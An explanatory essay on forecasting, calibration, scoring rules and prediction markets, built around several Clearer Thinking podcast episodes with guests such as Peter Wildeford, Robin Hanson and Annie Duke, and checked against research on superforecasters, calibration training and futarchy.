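# Forecasting and calibration on the Clearer Thinking podcast

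## The episodes, and the case for trusting people by their track record

Clearer Thinking is a weekly interview podcast that the mathematician and entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg has hosted since 2020. Each guest brings about four ideas to discuss with Greenberg for an hour or more. Greenberg also founded ClearerThinking.org, which offers free tools for reasoning and decision-making, including one for practising probability estimates. Some of his guests forecast as a job or a serious hobby. They put numerical probabilities on future events, record them and later check how they did. Five episodes bear on how to make, score and use such forecasts.

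| Guest | Episode and date | Background | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Wildeford | 127, October 2022 | Co-head of the research group Rethink Priorities; former data scientist; high-ranking amateur forecaster | Track records, forecasting sites, scoring |
| Robin Hanson | 174, September 2023 | Economist | Government by prediction markets |
| Doug Hubbard | 211, May 2024 | Consultant, author of *How to Measure Anything* | Measuring what seems unmeasurable |
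| Annie Duke | 213, June 2024 | Former poker champion, author of *Thinking in Bets* | Luck and the quality of decisions |
| Anthony Aguirre | 273, July 2025 | Physicist, co-founder of the forecasting site Metaculus | Control of advanced AI |

The archive is much larger. Play Podcasts counted 311 episodes of *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* in May 2026. Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours talked with Greenberg about why prediction markets are useful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came on to discuss noise, the random scatter in human judgements. Philip Tetlock, the political psychologist whose research underlies most of this subject, gave his long interviews to Wiblin's own show.

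Wildeford's episode, Clearer Thinking's *Forecasting the things that matter* (2022), makes the general case for forecasting. Wildeford and Greenberg probably recorded it in December 2021, some ten months before its release, so Wildeford's comments on the pandemic date from the middle of it. He says he had never heard of the Omicron variant of COVID three weeks earlier, and the World Health Organization named Omicron on 26 November 2021. Greenberg's own list of episodes, *curated conversations with brilliant effective altruists*, also includes Wildeford among the guests he had recorded but not yet released.

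### What counts as a forecast

A probability forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are written rules for judging afterwards whether the event happened. Most public talk about the future lacks at least two of these. Wildeford's example is whether Omicron would be a "big deal". Nobody can settle that at the end of the year, because each side can explain afterwards what it meant. He prefers questions about things that can be counted, such as whether the United States will see more than 200,000 cases in a week, or whether a stated share of hospitals will run out of intensive-care capacity.

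His number shows how easy it is to get this wrong. The United States was reporting more than half a million cases a week in early December 2021, so the answer would have been "yes" on the day he wrote the question, with or without Omicron. Perhaps he meant 200,000 a day, which the country passed before the end of the month, and cases reached roughly four times that level in January. Either way, a precise threshold is only useful if crossing it depends on what people are worried about.

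His other example is a technological optimist who says it won't be too long until everyone is using driverless cars. That could mean one year or twenty, and even after twenty years without them the optimist can still fall back on "probably". Wildeford suggests saying instead that 20% of taxi rides will take place in driverless cars by the end of 2025. This is better, but the 20% is a share of rides, not a probability, so we still can't tell how confident the speaker is. Wildeford seems to lose track of this distinction, since he then says that after a hundred such statements one could check whether 20% of his 20% claims had come true.

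A complete version might read, "There is a 10% chance that in December 2025 at least 20% of paid taxi and ride-hailing trips in the United States will take place with no human driver in the vehicle." (The 10% is made up for illustration.) The resolution criteria would have to specify whose count to use, whether a car with a safety driver qualifies, and what happens if nobody publishes a count. The event came nowhere near happening. Waymo, the largest American operator, was giving a few hundred thousand paid rides a week in 2025, while Uber alone handled over thirty million trips a day worldwide, deliveries included. A forecast of 10% would therefore look sensible today and one of 80% foolish, but Wildeford's original sentence gave no probability, so it can only be judged false.

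Verbal probabilities don't help much here because people interpret them differently. In a chart Greenberg describes, most people put "almost certainly" between 90% and 100%, but their readings of "improbable" range from about 1% to 50%. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, described the same problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His office had warned in 1951 of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

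Once people state probabilities, we can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. This takes many predictions, because a single outcome can't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. If a person makes a hundred claims at 70%, about seventy should come true. Ninety would mean that the person is underconfident, and fifty that they are overconfident.

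### Track record against prestige

Wildeford wants to use track records to decide whom to believe. He compares someone who went to Harvard and was completely wrong about the last five things they said with someone who never went to college and whose last five predictions all came true. He would listen to the second person, but he thinks society mostly listens to the first because it picks its experts by university, television appearances and general standing. He would like to see track records in nearly every field, though he is not proposing to replace hospital doctors with forecasters. His main target is commentary on politics and world affairs, where he says a columnist can be wrong year after year and keep the column. He would love to know whether the economist Paul Krugman or his more conservative colleague Gregory Mankiw has the better record, and complains that there isn't enough information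 to find out.

One of Wildeford's examples was a news site's report of White House rumours that Kamala Harris was too unpopular to run for president in 2024 and would go to the Supreme Court instead. He thought this was incredibly unlikely, and he turned out to be right. President Biden appointed Ketanji Brown Jackson to the next vacancy, and Harris became the Democratic candidate in 2024.

The Harvard comparison is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only five predictions. A person who guesses at even odds has a one in 32 chance of getting all five right, so among a thousand guessing pundits about thirty would have a perfect recent record, and the public would hear about those thirty. The argument needs long records, preferably ones that somebody was keeping before the results came in.

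Greenberg raises a related worry in the Clearer Thinking conversation, which is that a probabilistic forecaster always has an excuse. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecaster can point to the 30% chance that it wouldn't. Wildeford agrees, but replies that forecasters can be judged on many predictions. A weekly columnist who makes three predictions per column makes about 150 a year. The first year can count as practice (Wildeford says he was atrocious in his own first year), and after the second the columnist has a track record worth examining.

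Ten predictions are too few to reliably tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose a good forecaster's 70% claims come true 70% of the time, and a bad one's come true only half the time. After ten such claims each, the good one has a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right, and the bad one has a 17% chance of getting seven or more. After a hundred, the good one will nearly always get between 61 and 79 right, and the bad one between 40 and 60. But a columnist's 150 predictions won't all be made at 70% confidence. If they are spread evenly over ten levels of confidence, there are only fifteen at each, and a good forecaster could easily get anywhere from seven to thirteen of the fifteen 70% claims right. Fifteen forecasts about one election may also all fail together, so they provide much less evidence than fifteen independent ones. A year of scored columns would probably expose gross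 overconfidence, but it would not separate a good pundit from a very good one.

Questions also differ in difficulty. Greenberg points out that a pundit who sticks to easy predictions can look better than one who attempts hard and valuable ones. Wildeford replies that forecasters should reflect the difficulty in their probabilities, staying near 50% when they know little, or else decline to forecast and then stop talking about the subject. That can keep them calibrated, but it doesn't make two people comparable, because, as Greenberg later notes, anyone can be perfectly calibrated on balanced yes-or-no questions by answering 50% every time. Scores that also reward being informative, such as the Brier score, are worse for people who take on harder questions, and Wildeford hesitates to compare those scores between people unless the questions were very similar.

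The real solution is to have everyone answer the same questions, which columnists do not do. Doctors come closer because they see many similar cases, and they also learn the results fairly soon. Greenberg imagines them predicting which patients will recover on a given treatment and finding out each time whether they were right. The track-record idea may therefore suit medicine better than opinion columns, where Wildeford most wants it used.

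Greenberg doubts that successful pundits would agree to any of this, since they are doing well without forecasts and could only be proved wrong. Wildeford agrees, and predicts that the prestige system of punditry would disappear overnight if they tried. He puts his hope in listeners, who he says should favour sources that give probabilities, press people who make dubious claims for a number, and practise forecasting themselves. This is sensible advice for listeners, but it is a weak plan for changing the profession because it gives the best-known commentators no reason to go first. It also leaves a selection problem, because the people who publish their records will tend to be those who expect to look good.

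Greenberg then asks, more or less as a joke, whether it isn't convenient that a man who is good at forecasting wants us to trust people who are good at forecasting. Wildeford, who ranked 40th on Metaculus at the time, laughs and admits that podcast guests are there partly to promote themselves. He answers that listeners should look at the record and see whether it is any good. That is fair, since he is holding himself to his own standard, but his record can only show that he forecasts well. Researchers have studied the separate questions of whether past accuracy predicts future accuracy in general, and whether it does so better than expertise.

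### What the tournaments found

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group they did worse than simple statistical extrapolation, and the ones the media called on most were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. This strongly supports Wildeford's case against relying on prestige. However, the same experts easily beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing. Knowing something about the subject helped a great deal, but being a specialist added little beyond being well informed.

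The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, tested the other half of the argument. It was one of five research teams in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The teams all forecast the same questions on world events, nearly 500 in all. Tetlock and Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers, who gave probabilities and could revise them until a question closed. They also ran experiments, randomly assigning people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in groups. After the first year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them together in teams.

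Tetlock and Dan Gardner give the results in *Superforecasting* (2015). The project beat IARPA's control group, a plain average of other volunteers' forecasts, by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which the agency dropped the rival teams. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year. The finding that matters most for Wildeford is that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If their top scores in the first year had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second. So you can use a good record to decide whom to listen to next year, if it is long enough and everyone answered the same questions.

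Tetlock argues in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything* that probabilities can be meaningful even for one-off events such as Brexit, which some critics doubt. His test is to collect hundreds of events that clever people call unique and see whether anyone can forecast them. The best forecasters can, and they stay well calibrated over time. He estimates that they can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty, far more than just "likely" and "unlikely".

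It is less clear that superforecasters beat specialists. People often cite these results as evidence that superforecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts who had classified information. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin examined this claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The 30% figure compares the project's best method of combining forecasts with a thinly traded prediction market among the analysts, so some of the gap comes from how the forecasts were combined rather than from who made them.

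### Outsiders and the pandemic

Wildeford's main example in the Clearer Thinking episode is COVID. He says that people without epidemiological training seemed to be outperforming the experts, and his best case is Youyang Gu, a data scientist who had never worked on disease. Gu built a machine-learning model of the epidemic, published its projections at covid19-projections.com, scored them against what happened and kept adjusting the model. He also scored other groups' models, which those groups did much less often. According to Wildeford, Gu's model was the most accurate for a long time, ahead of one the American government used, until Gu closed the site in March 2021. Greenberg adds the caveat that the other models improved and the gap narrowed as people learned from each other.

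Wildeford's claim is wrong about lay people in general. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter tested it in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). They asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about the end of 2020, each with a range that should have a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than even the most numerate quarter of the public, but they were still badly overconfident. On average, 1.8 of an expert's four ranges contained the answer, when a well-calibrated expert would have averaged three.

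Wildeford could answer that he meant practised forecasters, not random members of the public, and the evidence for them is more favourable. The largest evaluation of American models, Cramer, Ray, Lopez and colleagues' *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022), covers forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021 by academic, commercial and independent groups. Of the 27 models that took part consistently, a third failed to beat a naive baseline, so the fact that professionals had built a model was little guarantee of its accuracy. The most consistently accurate forecast was an ensemble that combined dozens of groups' predictions every week. Gu had left the field well before the end of that period, so the study doesn't show how he would have ranked over the whole of it.

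Gu's model also drew on epidemiology. He put a machine-learning layer on top of a classic infectious-disease model that sorts a population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered, and he fitted the settings to the data. He was an outsider by training, but he borrowed the experts' theory and added the habit of checking his results. His success is good evidence for tracking the accuracy of forecasts, but rather weaker evidence that people who do so can manage without the experts.

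## Scoring forecasts and learning calibration

Judging people by their record requires a way to score their probabilities against the outcomes. Counting correct calls isn't enough. Greenberg points out in the Clearer Thinking episode with Wildeford that someone who gave 99% to an event that didn't happen was much more wrong than someone who gave it 52%, though both thought it more likely than not.

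### Brier and logarithmic scores

The first measure Wildeford describes is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for someone who is certain and wrong every time.

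Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Anna says 50% every time, so she is always off by 0.5 and her Brier score is 0.25. Ben gives 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. He is off by 0.2 on eight events and by 0.8 on two, so his score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben separates the likely events from the unlikely ones. Statisticians call that ability resolution, and the Brier score rewards it along with calibration.

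The Brier score squares errors to encourage people to report what they believe. Suppose you believe an event is 70% likely. If you report 70%, your expected score is 0.21, and if you exaggerate to 100%, it is 0.30, which is worse. Without squaring, your expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so exaggerating would improve it. A scoring rule is "proper" if nobody can expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe.

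The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and a lower score is again better. The two scores differ mostly for extremely confident forecasts.

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 (just under) | 9.21 |
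| 100% | 1.00 | infinite |

Before the riot of 6 January 2021, Wildeford's brother predicted with extreme confidence that the crowd would not get into the Senate building, because nothing like that had happened since the War of 1812. Wildeford says a logarithmic scoring rule basically ruins his brother's forecasting career forever.

That is literally true only if the brother said 100%, and Wildeford doesn't give the number. A miss at 99.99% carries about the same penalty as thirteen questions answered at 50%. Spread over 150 forecasts, it adds 0.06 to the average, which is damaging but recoverable. The brother's reasoning was also flawed. Two quiet centuries are good evidence about an ordinary day at the Capitol, but very few of those days had a large, angry crowd outside trying to stop an election count.

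Greenberg replies that a severe penalty may sometimes be right, such as when someone is 99.99% confident that there won't be a nuclear war and then there is one. He says people tend to subtract probabilities, so one in 100 and one in 10,000 both look like "about zero", though the first is a hundred times the second. The difference is obvious in a bet that the event won't happen. To win $1, you should risk at most $99 if the event's probability is one in 100, but you could risk $9,999 if it is one in 10,000. Wildeford says he has no great thoughts on which rule to prefer, and that the real problem is that 99% of people don't score themselves at all.

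He is probably right about priorities, but the choice of score has some effect on what a learner learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained a language model to forecast, using different proper scores as the reward, and tested each version on 965 new questions. The versions trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores each did best on the score they were trained on, and the logarithmic version also had the lowest calibration error.

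### A scoring rule for beginners

Greenberg worked on this problem while building Calibrate Your Judgment, the practice tool on ClearerThinking.org, with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy wanted a game to train its own staff, as it explained in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, and also planned to release it to the public. The tool has thousands of questions on topics such as trivia, simple maths and politics. Users get a score after each answer and can see a chart of their calibration.

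Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that a scoring rule for learners needs more than properness. Users should be able to tell at a glance whether they did well. They should gain points when they are right, lose points when they are wrong and get zero for a pure guess. Scores should have a known maximum, and a minimum so that one bad mistake can't make the rest of the game pointless.

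The usual scoring rules don't meet these criteria. Lower Brier scores are better, with zero the best possible. The closely related quadratic score confuses users because it awards points on a true/false question to anyone who gives the right answer more than about a 29% chance. The standard logarithmic score is never positive and has no lower limit, and Greenberg suspects that a few enormous losses would scare learners out of stating high confidence.

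His solution, which he calls the Practical scoring rule, takes the logarithmic score, subtracts what a pure guess would have earned, and rescales the result so that the maximum is 10. For a true/false question:

Points if right = 10 × ln(p / 0.5) / ln(0.99 / 0.5)

Points if wrong = 10 × ln((1 − p) / 0.5) / ln(0.99 / 0.5)

Here p is the user's confidence in the chosen answer, which the tool limits to between 50% and 99%.

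| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.7 | −3.3 |
| 70% | 4.9 | −7.5 |
| 80% | 6.9 | −13.4 |
| 90% | 8.6 | −23.6 |
| 99% | 10 | −57.3 |

The rule is still proper. Someone who is really 80% sure gains 2.8 points on average by saying so, and loses 3.5 on average by claiming 99%. With four options instead of two, a pure guess has a 25% chance of being right, and the formula changes so that 25% earns zero. (If you check the worst loss against the paper, note that the fraction printed there is upside down, though the number beside it, −57.27, is correct.)

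The 99% cap creates the floor. It also means that the tool can't teach the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which was the subject of the exchange about nuclear war. Greenberg defends the cap by arguing that people can't feel such small differences, and that practising on one-in-a-thousand events would take an unrealistic number of rounds. This is reasonable for a training game, but a good score doesn't measure how well someone handles rare catastrophes.

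For questions that ask for a range, such as the year of some event, he knowingly chose a scoring rule that isn't proper. The proper rules he considered give the same score wherever the truth falls inside the range, and they can take points away from a user whose range was correct. His own rule gives the most points when the truth lies in the middle of a narrow range. However, a user can sometimes score better by giving a range other than the honest one, which is unfortunate because both Greenberg and Wildeford say they learned from practice that their ranges were too narrow.

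### Two personal records

Wildeford says on the podcast that he has made 255 predictions on Twitter since the start of 2021, 149 of which have resolved. His average Brier score is 0.159. His 80% intervals, the ranges that should contain the answer 80% of the time, have contained it about 70% of the time, so he plans to widen them.

Wildeford's score of 0.159 is almost the same as Ben's. Wildeford compares it with the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%, but this comparison overstates the skill of anyone whose questions mostly come out the same way. If only one event in five happens, a person who says 20% every time scores 0.16 without knowing anything about the individual questions. Wildeford doesn't say what share of his events happened, so we can't tell from the score alone how much skill it reflects. The 106 open predictions also make the score harder to interpret, because a question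 like "Will this happen by December?" closes early only if the answer is yes. A half-finished record therefore tends to contain too many events that happened.

Greenberg has logged about 117 predictions, mostly about his own life, on PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts. Events he gave a 50% chance happened 47% of the time, and those he gave a 60% chance happened 67% of the time. He calls this quite calibrated.

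It may be, but a small group of forecasts is weak evidence, as with the columnist's fifteen claims at 70%. If a calibrated forecaster makes n independent forecasts at probability p, the share that come true has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For those fifteen claims, that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 15), or about 12 percentage points. Greenberg doesn't say how many predictions are in each of his groups. If there are twenty at 60%, the standard error is 11 points, and his seven-point gap could easily be luck. The same result would be unsurprising from someone whose 60% claims really come true 75% of the time. A forecaster needs 84 forecasts at 70% alone to bring that group's standard error down to five points.

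### Updating by odds

Forecasters also have to change their probabilities when news comes in, and Greenberg thinks this is much easier with odds. Suppose you think the odds that your preferred politician will win are 3 to 1, or 75%. You then see evidence that is five times as likely to turn up if she is going to win as if she is going to lose. This ratio of 5 to 1 is the Bayes factor. Multiplying your original odds by it gives 15 to 1, which is a probability of 15/(15 + 1), or about 94%.

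Counting cases gives the same answer. If the politician wins 300 of 400 such races, and the evidence turns up in half of the wins and a tenth of the 100 losses, then it turns up in 150 wins and 10 losses, which is 15 to 1 again.

The hard part is knowing that the factor is five and not, say, two, which would give 6 to 1, or 86%. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If the evidence was a poll, and another pollster reaches the same people in the same week, multiplying by five again would take you to 75 to 1, or nearly 99%, on very little new information. Wildeford likes the method but finds it hard to think in odds, so he converts probabilities to odds and back.

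### What one outcome says about a decision

Annie Duke describes the same problem with decisions. In Clearer Thinking's *Two things shape the course of your life* (2024), she says that only luck and the quality of our decisions determine how our lives turn out, and that we constantly confuse the two by judging decisions by their results, a mistake she calls "resulting".

Her main example is the Super Bowl of February 2015. The Seattle Seahawks were four points behind the New England Patriots with 26 seconds left. They were one yard from the goal line and had three attempts to score and one timeout. Everyone expected their coach, Pete Carroll, to call a run. He called a pass, Malcolm Butler of the Patriots intercepted it, and Seattle lost. Commentators called Carroll's decision the worst play call in Super Bowl history.

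Duke defends the call with arithmetic. An incomplete pass stops the clock and a failed run usually doesn't, so Carroll had time for two runs, or for a pass and then two runs. Passing added the risk of an interception, which she puts at about 1%. She also assumes that a run scores half the time, so two runs would score 75% of the time. Passing first is then better if the pass scores more than 3% of the time. Even with a 10% risk of interception, the pass would only need to score 30% of the time. This calculation leaves out sacks and penalties, but it has a wide margin for error.

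A single result is usually weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Suppose good decisions work out 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. One success multiplies the odds that the decision was good by 1.5, so if you started at even odds, the probability rises to only 60%. Seven successes in ten similar decisions multiply the odds by about five. Duke makes the same point with games. Chess involves so little luck that you can learn a good deal about who is better from one game, but you learn almost nothing from one hand of poker.

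An outcome that the forecast had nearly ruled out deserves more attention than she gives it. An interception is ten times as likely if the true risk is 10% as if it is 1%, so seeing one should make you more suspicious of the 1% estimate. If that estimate came from a long record of similar plays, and you would have given 50 to 1 against the 10% figure, you should now give 5 to 1, so Carroll's call still looks fine. The brother's forecast about the Capitol had no comparable record behind it, so the surprise should count against it more heavily.

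Duke advises people to write down their forecasts before they act, at least for decisions that matter. For each option, they should list the possible outcomes, how likely each one is and how much they would gain or lose. Multiplying each gain or loss by its probability and adding the results gives the option's expected value. She dislikes lists of pros and cons because they omit size and probability, so "I could die" takes up the same space as "I might get a rash". She thinks we already make forecasts whenever we choose, and that making them explicit lets other people find the flaws and lets us learn from them later.

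She also suggests asking for advice without revealing what happened. When she discussed a poker hand, she described it only up to the decision, because anyone who knew the outcome would interpret the hand to fit it. She mentions a start-up that needed this kind of discipline. Its vitamin D gummies sold very well during the pandemic, and the founders credited their own brilliance and dropped other products before sales collapsed.

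Her advice on bet sizes contains a mistake that could cost a listener money. She imagines a coin flip that pays $2 for heads and costs $1 for tails, and says that under the Kelly criterion, a formula for making a bankroll grow as fast as possible, you should stake half your money. The correct Kelly stake is a quarter, which she calls the cautious "half Kelly" bet. If you stake half, a win doubles your money and a loss halves it, so one of each leaves you where you started. If you stake a quarter, one of each leaves you 12.5% richer.

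### Whether calibration training works

Controlled studies find that training can improve calibration, but much of the gain seems to come from people becoming less confident. The newest study is *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices estimated the chance that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practised with the right answer shown after each image. Then they saw an AI's judgement after making each of their own, and finally they worked without help.

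The AI was right 94% of the time for everyone, but some participants saw cautious probabilities, some saw well-calibrated and therefore nearly certain ones, and some saw verdicts without probabilities. Only the group that saw cautious probabilities became better calibrated on their own, with the calibration part of their Brier score falling from about 0.06 to 0.04. Their accuracy improved no more than anyone else's, so they had probably learned to be less confident in general rather than to tell hard cells from easy ones.

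Very overconfident people benefit from toning down their forecasts. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 national security officials of NATO countries and their partners. Statements they considered 90% likely were true less than 60% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), the training showed them data on how overconfident people are.

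Greenberg's own rule, the Practical scoring rule, has done less well. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which participants picked the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third also got Practical scores and a summary of their over- or underconfidence. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. These experiments are the most direct test of the rule, but both used a single type of question, so they don't rule out a benefit from hours of varied practice with the full tool.

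Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024) shows the danger of merely lowering confidence. Seventy Canadian analysts took a three- to four-hour course from Hubbard Decision Research, the firm of Doug Hubbard, another of Greenberg's guests. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. But the analysts started out underconfident on true/false questions, and the course made them more so. Those who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. The study had no control group, but a general improvement in self-knowledge should have helped on both tasks.

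*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* offers some support for Greenberg's idea of giving doctors regular feedback. Researchers randomly assigned 125 Dutch interns to receive feedback or no feedback on twenty chest X-rays, then tested them on ten more. Confidence matched accuracy more closely among the interns who received feedback, though they may simply have become better at reading X-rays.

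These tests relied mostly on questions that already had answers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) provides the newest result on forecasts of real events. It revisits the IARPA tournament and compares 214 new forecasters randomly assigned to probability training with 199 who got none. Training changed how they explained their forecasts but did not reliably make them more accurate, though a modest benefit could easily go undetected in a sample of about 400.

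In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over eleven weeks. Less than half an hour of general training in an app modestly improved both their calibration and their Brier scores. The analysis relied on matching similar students, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept.

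The best evidence that training carries over still comes from a short course that the Good Judgment Project gave some of its volunteers. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the project's four years. But the course taught several reasoning techniques at once, including looking up how often similar events had happened before, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better calibration.

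## Prediction markets, and Robin Hanson's proposal to govern by them

Columnists have little reason to track how often their predictions come true. Prediction markets pay people for being right, so they don't rely on forecasters being conscientious enough to check their own accuracy. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

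Wildeford's example in the Clearer Thinking episode is a contract that costs 20 cents. If the event has a 20% chance, the contract pays 20 cents on average and a buyer breaks even. Someone who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so she keeps buying, which uses up the cheap offers and raises the price. Someone who puts it at 10% sells, which pushes the price down. Wildeford adds that, over time, bad forecasters lose their money and leave, while good ones have more to bet.

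### Markets and Metaculus

Metaculus collects probabilities without bets. Wildeford calls it a "reputation market" and thinks both methods work well.

| | Prediction market | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| What a forecaster can lose | Money | Points and rank |
| Who counts for most | Whoever bets most | In one version, people with better records |
| Other traders | Someone must take the other side | Not needed |
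| Fees | Usually | None |
| Questions | Mostly popular ones that settle soon | Almost anything, including the distant future |

Wildeford thinks money makes people take a question more seriously. He remembers a Metaculus question about Elon Musk that attracted thousands of newcomers, whose poor forecasts skewed the result. They lost no money by forecasting badly. Metaculus had a partial remedy at the time, a second forecast weighted by past accuracy, but it hid this forecast until the question closed so that people wouldn't copy it. Until then, visitors saw a median that favoured recent forecasts.

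Fees can keep a market price wrong even when everybody knows it is wrong. PredictIt, then a leading American site for political bets, took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. Suppose a candidate with no chance of winning traded at 5 cents. You could bet 95 cents against him and be sure to get $1, but after both fees you would have about 94.5 cents, less than you bet. Wildeford thought many of PredictIt's prices for the 2024 election were off but didn't bet, mainly because of the long wait but also because of the fees.

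### The cost of waiting

Suppose a contract costs 90 cents and is certain to pay $1 in ten years. Its annual return r solves 0.90 × (1 + r)¹⁰ = 1, so r is about 1.1%. A savings account paying 4% would turn the same 90 cents into $1.33. To match the account, the contract would have to cost less than 68 cents, so a contract that is certain to pay could trade at a price that looks like a 68% chance. Over one year, the same effect lowers the price by only about 4 cents, which fits Wildeford's view that markets are useful one or two years ahead.

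Hanson points out that traders don't have to wait for the event, because they can sell as soon as other people come to share their view. This helps if evidence arrives gradually. An exchange can also pay interest on the money it holds, as Kalshi, an American exchange, began to do in 2024. Radde (2026) reports in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* that traders had already exchanged about $3 billion on the 2028 presidential race by November 2026. That figure counts every resale, though, so it doesn't show that many people are willing to hold a bet for two years.

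### A market for dismissing a chief executive

Hanson has written about prediction markets since 1988 and mainly wants to use them to make decisions. In Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), he starts with company boards, which he thinks are too friendly with chief executives to fire them when they should.

His decision market adds two markets in the company's shares. Trades in the first count only if the executive has left by the end of the quarter, and trades in the second count only if the executive is still there. When a market's condition fails, the exchange cancels its trades and returns the money. The first price therefore estimates what the company is worth without the executive, and the second estimates its worth with the executive. If the first is higher, the board should dismiss the executive. The company could attract informed traders by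 subsidising an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and on average loses money to people who know more.

Greenberg asks what happens if boards mostly dismiss executives when something has gone wrong. Suppose a company is worth 80 in bad times and 120 in good times, and dismissing the executive would add 5 in either. If 90% of dismissals but only 10% of retentions happen in bad times, the prices are:

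Price if dismissed = 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 125 = 89

Price if kept = 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 120 = 116

Dismissing the executive always helps the company, yet the market prices the company 27 higher if the executive stays. Each price correctly estimates what the company will be worth if that decision is taken, but the decision is also evidence about the conditions the company faces.

Hanson accepts that this can happen, and calls it decision selection bias. He replies that the bias disappears at the moment of decision if the prices already reflect whatever the board knows. So everyone must know when the decision is coming, and the board, or people it informs, must be free to trade.

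This works if the traders learn everything the board knows. If they all know that times are bad, the price is 85 with a dismissal and 80 without, and the board gets the right advice. But a little secrecy is enough to make the advice wrong. Suppose good and bad times start out equally likely, and the board dismisses in 90% of bad times and 10% of good ones, which produces the prices above. If the board knows that times are bad but the traders are only 95% sure, the price is 85 with a dismissal and 93 without, so the advice is still wrong. The traders have to be more than 98% sure for it to be right.

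Letting insiders trade may not close that gap. Hanson says they needn't scare off ordinary investors, because they can buy in one market and sell in the other without betting on the company's overall value. But here the directors' secret is whether the company is worth about 80 or about 120. A director who knows it is 80 can sell at 93 in the market that assumes the executive stays. If her selling persuades the board to dismiss the executive, the exchange cancels her trade, so she profits from her information only if the board doesn't act on it.

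### The dispute over cause and effect

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made the general objection that conditional markets estimate P(A|B), the chance of A if you observe B, when a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if you make B happen. For example, people with high vitamin D levels die at about half the rate of people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner, so the difference in death rates doesn't tell you what a supplement would do.

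Dynomight thinks the problem remains even if the prices make the decision. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on each coin, someone flips the one with the higher price, and bets on the other are cancelled. A trader should pay more for B, because if other people discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall below A's, A will be flipped instead, and the trader will get their money back.

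Bolton Bailey ran this as a market on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Traders bid B up to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. That early price was badly misleading, but the method still led to a good choice because the truth came out before the decision. Following the final prices would give heads 84% of the time, against 60% for always flipping A.

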